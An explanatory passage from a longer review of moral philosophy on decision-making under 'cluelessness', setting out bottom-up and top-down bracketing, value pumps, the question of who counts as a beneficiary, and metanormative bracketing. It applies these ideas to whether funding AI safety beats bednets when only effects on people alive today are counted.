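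Kollin and colleagues answer that Hedden assumes a particular view of how reasons combine. On the bottom-up view, a beneficiary for whom the comparison is indeterminate supplies no reason either way. That makes the view consistent, but anyone who adopted imprecise credences because of mild sweetening still has to explain how a small bonus can settle what to do without settling which option is better.

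### When the two forms disagree

In the paper's main test case, an event could have any probability from 0 to 1, and the choice between A and B doesn't affect it. The table shows what each person gets.

| | A, if the event happens | B, if the event happens | A, if it doesn't | B, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
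| Total | 11 | 20 | 11 | 20 |

Person 1 is better off with A whatever happens. A is better for person 2 only if the event's probability is above two thirds, and better for person 3 only if it is below one third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore drops persons 2 and 3 and chooses A. But whether or not the event happens, B produces a total of 20 and A a total of 11. The comparison is determinate for the three people together, so top-down bracketing chooses B.

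Choosing A violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option with a higher total in every possible state is better. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down form, which never contradicts a ranking that holds under all the functions. They also consider using bottom-up bracketing only when the overall comparison is indeterminate, but this doesn't remove the problem. If a fourth person could gain or lose 100, depending on something unrelated, the total becomes indeterminate and bottom-up bracketing again selects A, based on person 1 alone. Top-down bracketing drops the fourth person and still selects B.

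The top-down form can also, oddly, choose one option for each part of a group and another for the whole group. Suppose a fourth person gets exactly what person 1 gets, and the four people are split into two pairs, with persons 2 and 3 in different pairs. Top-down bracketing chooses A for each pair. But it chooses B for all four people together, because persons 2 and 3 then count as a group. Kollin and colleagues think this is reasonable, since the gains of one make up for the losses of the other only when someone considers the two together.

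### Cycles

Both forms can also rank options in a circle. In another example from the paper, a choice between X, Y and Z affects two people, and the probabilities are again unknown.

| Comparison | Person 1 | Person 2 | Both | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | +1 | −18 to +8 | −17 to +9 | X |
| Y minus Z | +1 | −18 to +10 | −17 to +11 | Y |
| Z minus X | −2 | +8 to +10 | +6 to +8 | Z |

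Person 2 is ignored in two comparisons but counted in the third, which makes the ranking circular. If all three options are available at once, Kollin and colleagues suggest excluding an option only when another option beats both it and everything it beats. This rule permits all three options.

A series of offers creates a more serious problem. Suppose someone has X and can first swap it for X-minus, which is slightly worse for both people. If they refuse, they can swap X for Y, and if they refuse that too, they can swap X for Z. Reasoning backwards, they see that they would take Z at the last step. The second step is therefore a choice between Y and Z, and they would take Y. That makes the first step a choice between X-minus and Y, and bracketing favours X-minus because person 1 is still better off with it than with Y. They end up with X-minus, although they could have kept X by refusing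 every offer. This is a value pump, similar to the money pumps described earlier.

To avoid it, Kollin and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and give priority to verdicts on which every function agrees. Under every function, Z is better in total than X and X-minus, and the person can reach Z by refusing the first two offers. That person should therefore rule out any plan that ends with X or X-minus, then use bracketing to choose between the remaining plans, which leads to Y. No plan that survives the first stage can leave them value-pumped.

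The drawback is that they must choose Y over X-minus, although bracketing would favour X-minus if those were the only two options. Kollin and colleagues also doubt that their version deals properly with information. It may not recommend research that might reveal how a project affects people whom the donor currently leaves out, which is a serious gap for donors who hope to become less clueless.

### Who counts as a beneficiary?

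*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, argues that Kollin and colleagues gave up the bottom-up form too easily. It shared second prize with Vinding's essay in the cluelessness competition. The essay argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. In the case with totals of 11 and 20, person 1 can object to B, while persons 2 and 3 have no objection to either option, given the chooser's credences. The essay concludes that an altruist should choose A, even though this violates statewise dominance.

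The essay supports this with a case from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. An infinite line of people has one person at every whole-number welfare level, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at each level, so anyone who looks only at the levels will see no improvement, even though every person is better off. The case is a good reason to ask how each individual fares. However, everyone in it gains for certain, so it doesn't show that we should ignore people whose gains and losses are uncertain.

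One of the competition's judges doubted that A is better for someone and worse for nobody. In comments published by Aldred and Tremlett, the judge uses the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 under B. Twiggy is person 3 if the event happens and person 2 if it doesn't, and gets nothing under A in either case. A is therefore certain to be worse by 20 for Twiggy, better by 10 for the other of persons 2 and 3, and better by 1 for person 1. If these are the beneficiaries, every comparison is determinate and bottom-up bracketing chooses B. A defender could say that Twiggy is a description rather than a person, but then the theory needs an account of what makes someone the same person in different possible outcomes.

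Future people make this harder, because almost any action changes who will be born. Clifton, another judge, gives the example of Alice, who will have a happy life if we choose A and never exist if we choose B. If not existing counts as a welfare of zero, A is better for Alice, so bracketing can't set her aside. B is better for huge numbers of other possible people for the same reason. The total effect on all these people is indeterminate, so bracketing gives no more guidance than maximality.

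Impartial Partially doubts that people who never exist have a welfare level. But we still have a reason not to create someone who would suffer terribly. Suppose action A would save Mel from malaria, a benefit of 5, and might also create Alice with a life worth −10. If the probability of creating Alice could be anything from 0 to 1, the expected total ranges from −5 to +5, and Impartial Partially accepts that an altruist should then have no preference. If Alice's life could instead turn out either good or bad on balance, her welfare is set aside, and the altruist should prefer A because it benefits Mel. In a later reply, Impartial Partially conceded that cluelessness may remain in actual decisions, depending on how many people are in Alice's position.

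Another possibility is to treat regions of space and time as the beneficiaries. Clifton (2025) explains why this might give more guidance in *Bracketing cluelessness*, a less formal account of the theory. A region in the far future might contain one happy person if we choose A and a different happy person if we choose B. We can't say which is more likely, so we set the region aside, whereas counting the two people separately would have given us reasons for opposite choices. But Clifton acknowledges that regions don't seem to matter morally. A judge of the competition preferred person-moments, short stretches of one person's life, but was pessimistic that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would guide action.

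Even with a fixed list of people, leaving someone out can seem wrong. The forum user tobycrisford imagines an action that gives him a snack but leaves broken glass in the ground, which will probably injure someone in 100 years, and that also has large long-run effects he can't weigh. Suppose the snack is worth 1 and the injury −20, while the other effects on the injured person could be anything from −100 to +100. Bracketing leaves that person out, so it favors taking the snack. Impartial Partially replies that a society where buried glass still injures people can't have changed so much that the effect on the victim is unclear. If it really is unclear, the victim has no complaint about the overall effect, although there are other moral reasons not to injure people. The reply is more convincing about the glass than about the principle, because bracketing still ignores a known injury when the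 other effects on the victim are uncertain enough.

### Bracketing moral views

The same method can apply to moral views instead of beneficiaries. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) starts from the problem that a weighted average of several views can fail to rank options if one of the views doesn't rank them. For instance, Jane was still undecided when she gave impartial altruism 90% of the weight and her promise 10%. Under metanormative bracketing, she looks for the largest sets of views that together rank her options. The promise favours staying, but adding impartial altruism makes the comparison indeterminate again, so she leaves impartial altruism out and stays.

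Unlike lexical filtering, this method lets her weigh how much is at stake for each view she keeps. It also rules out kicking the puppy, since the views that give a verdict overwhelmingly condemn it. DiGiovanni thinks moral views are a more natural unit than people or regions, because someone unsure about morality already compares options by asking what each view recommends.

But it isn't always obvious what counts as one view. In Lappalainen's example, Elena finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can leak it to the press or report it inside her company. The table shows two ways of describing the same moral outlook, with positive numbers favouring a leak.

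| Description | View | Weight | Advantage of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two views | Mostly impartial consequentialism | 60% | 45 to 200 |
| | Virtue ethics | 40% | −70 |
| Four views | Impartial consequentialism | 30% | 100 to 300 |
| | Partial consequentialism | 30% | −10 to 100 |
| | Virtue ethics that stresses honesty | 20% | −40 |
| | Virtue ethics that stresses loyalty | 20% | −100 |

Under both descriptions, the weighted total runs from −1 to +92. With two views, each view is a largest set by itself. The two disagree, so Elena may leak or not. With four views, there are three largest sets, each leaving out a different view other than impartial consequentialism. All three sets favour leaking, so she must leak, even though her values have not changed.

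For AI safety, more depends on which views someone gives weight to. A view that uses precise best guesses about the far future does rank the options, so it isn't set aside, and the enormous numbers it assigns could determine the overall ranking. DiGiovanni replies that numbers from different views don't automatically share a scale, and that the reasons for acting on precise guesses are weak. He thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours near-term work, but someone who finds Lewis's defence of best guesses convincing could use the same method and fund AI safety. DiGiovanni makes an exception for a person whose friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs advice. He argues that thinking about the question sacrifices little by near-term standards, so the person should give the advice that is best according to the long-term views they take seriously.

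### Is an AI catastrophe a near-term harm?

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people usually know more about an action's effects on those alive in the near future than on those in the far future. They argue that this holds even if some events, such as extinction, would make the far future predictable, because the path from a donation to such an event is too complicated to judge. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who points out that reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that warnings about catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm.

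However, an AI catastrophe could come within the lifetimes of people who now sleep under bednets. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* argues that appeals to the distant future are an inefficient way to make people worry about something that could soon kill them and everyone they know. Even *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* agrees that if AI replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, though a short-term rather than an astronomical one.

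Suppose, then, that we set aside effects on future generations, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive. For comparison, $1 billion spent on bednets saves about 250,000 lives at $4,000 each. The second row covers risk reductions from the Greaves and MacAskill figure to ten times that figure.

| Effect of $1 billion on the risk | Living people saved, in expectation | Safety work or doing nothing? | Safety work or bednets? |
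|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 320,000 to 800,000 | Safety work | Safety work |
| Lowers it by 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 80,000 to 800,000 | Safety work | No preference |
| Anything from raising it by 10⁻⁶ to lowering it by 10⁻⁴ | −8,000 to 800,000 | No preference | Bednets |

In the second row, people who would get a net are better off with nets, and everyone else is better off with safety work. Nobody is set aside, and the total could favour either option, so neither form of bracketing settles the choice.

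The last row is the most damaging for AI safety. If the work might raise the risk even slightly, the comparison is indeterminate for everyone who wouldn't get a net. Setting them aside leaves only the people who would get one, and their interests favour bednets. Top-down bracketing gives the same result, because no group is better off with safety work under every function. A small possibility of harm, which left the donor without a preference under maximality, can therefore make the donor prefer another cause under bracketing, even though safety work might save three times as many lives.

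A commenter on Clifton's post suggested that AI might soon kill the people bednets save. DiGiovanni answered that he doubts any known project lowers AI risk in expectation. Charbel Raphael, in another discussion, argues that people can identify extinction as a specific problem and reduce its probability without modelling every later effect. Bracketing spares donors from modelling those later effects, but they still have to answer DiGiovanni's doubt.

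Some safety policies have other effects on people alive today. A pause in AI development might delay medicines that would save people who are now old or ill. A pause could then be good for a healthy child and bad for a dying patient, or its value could be indeterminate for both if nobody knows how much it lowers the risk. Control research that doesn't slow progress avoids this problem.

The choice of beneficiaries also matters. People alive today exist whichever option a donor chooses, so they don't raise the problem of Alice. But if AI could extend their lives by centuries, their welfare would depend on much of the future that the donor hoped to set aside. Treating regions of space and time as beneficiaries causes a different problem. A region of Earth in 2060 might contain people if safety work succeeds and conscious machines if it fails. If the machines could have better lives than the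 people, the donor can't weigh the effect on that region and sets it aside, along with the harm of killing the people who would have lived there.

DiGiovanni also expects the best animal welfare projects to beat AI risk work once far-future effects are set aside. But those projects have unclear effects too. In Clifton's example, persuading people to eat less meat spares farmed animals but leaves more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. One largest group can then favour the campaign while another opposes it, so top-down bracketing doesn't rank it above doing nothing. It would rank a safety project above doing nothing if the project clearly lowered the risk to people alive today.
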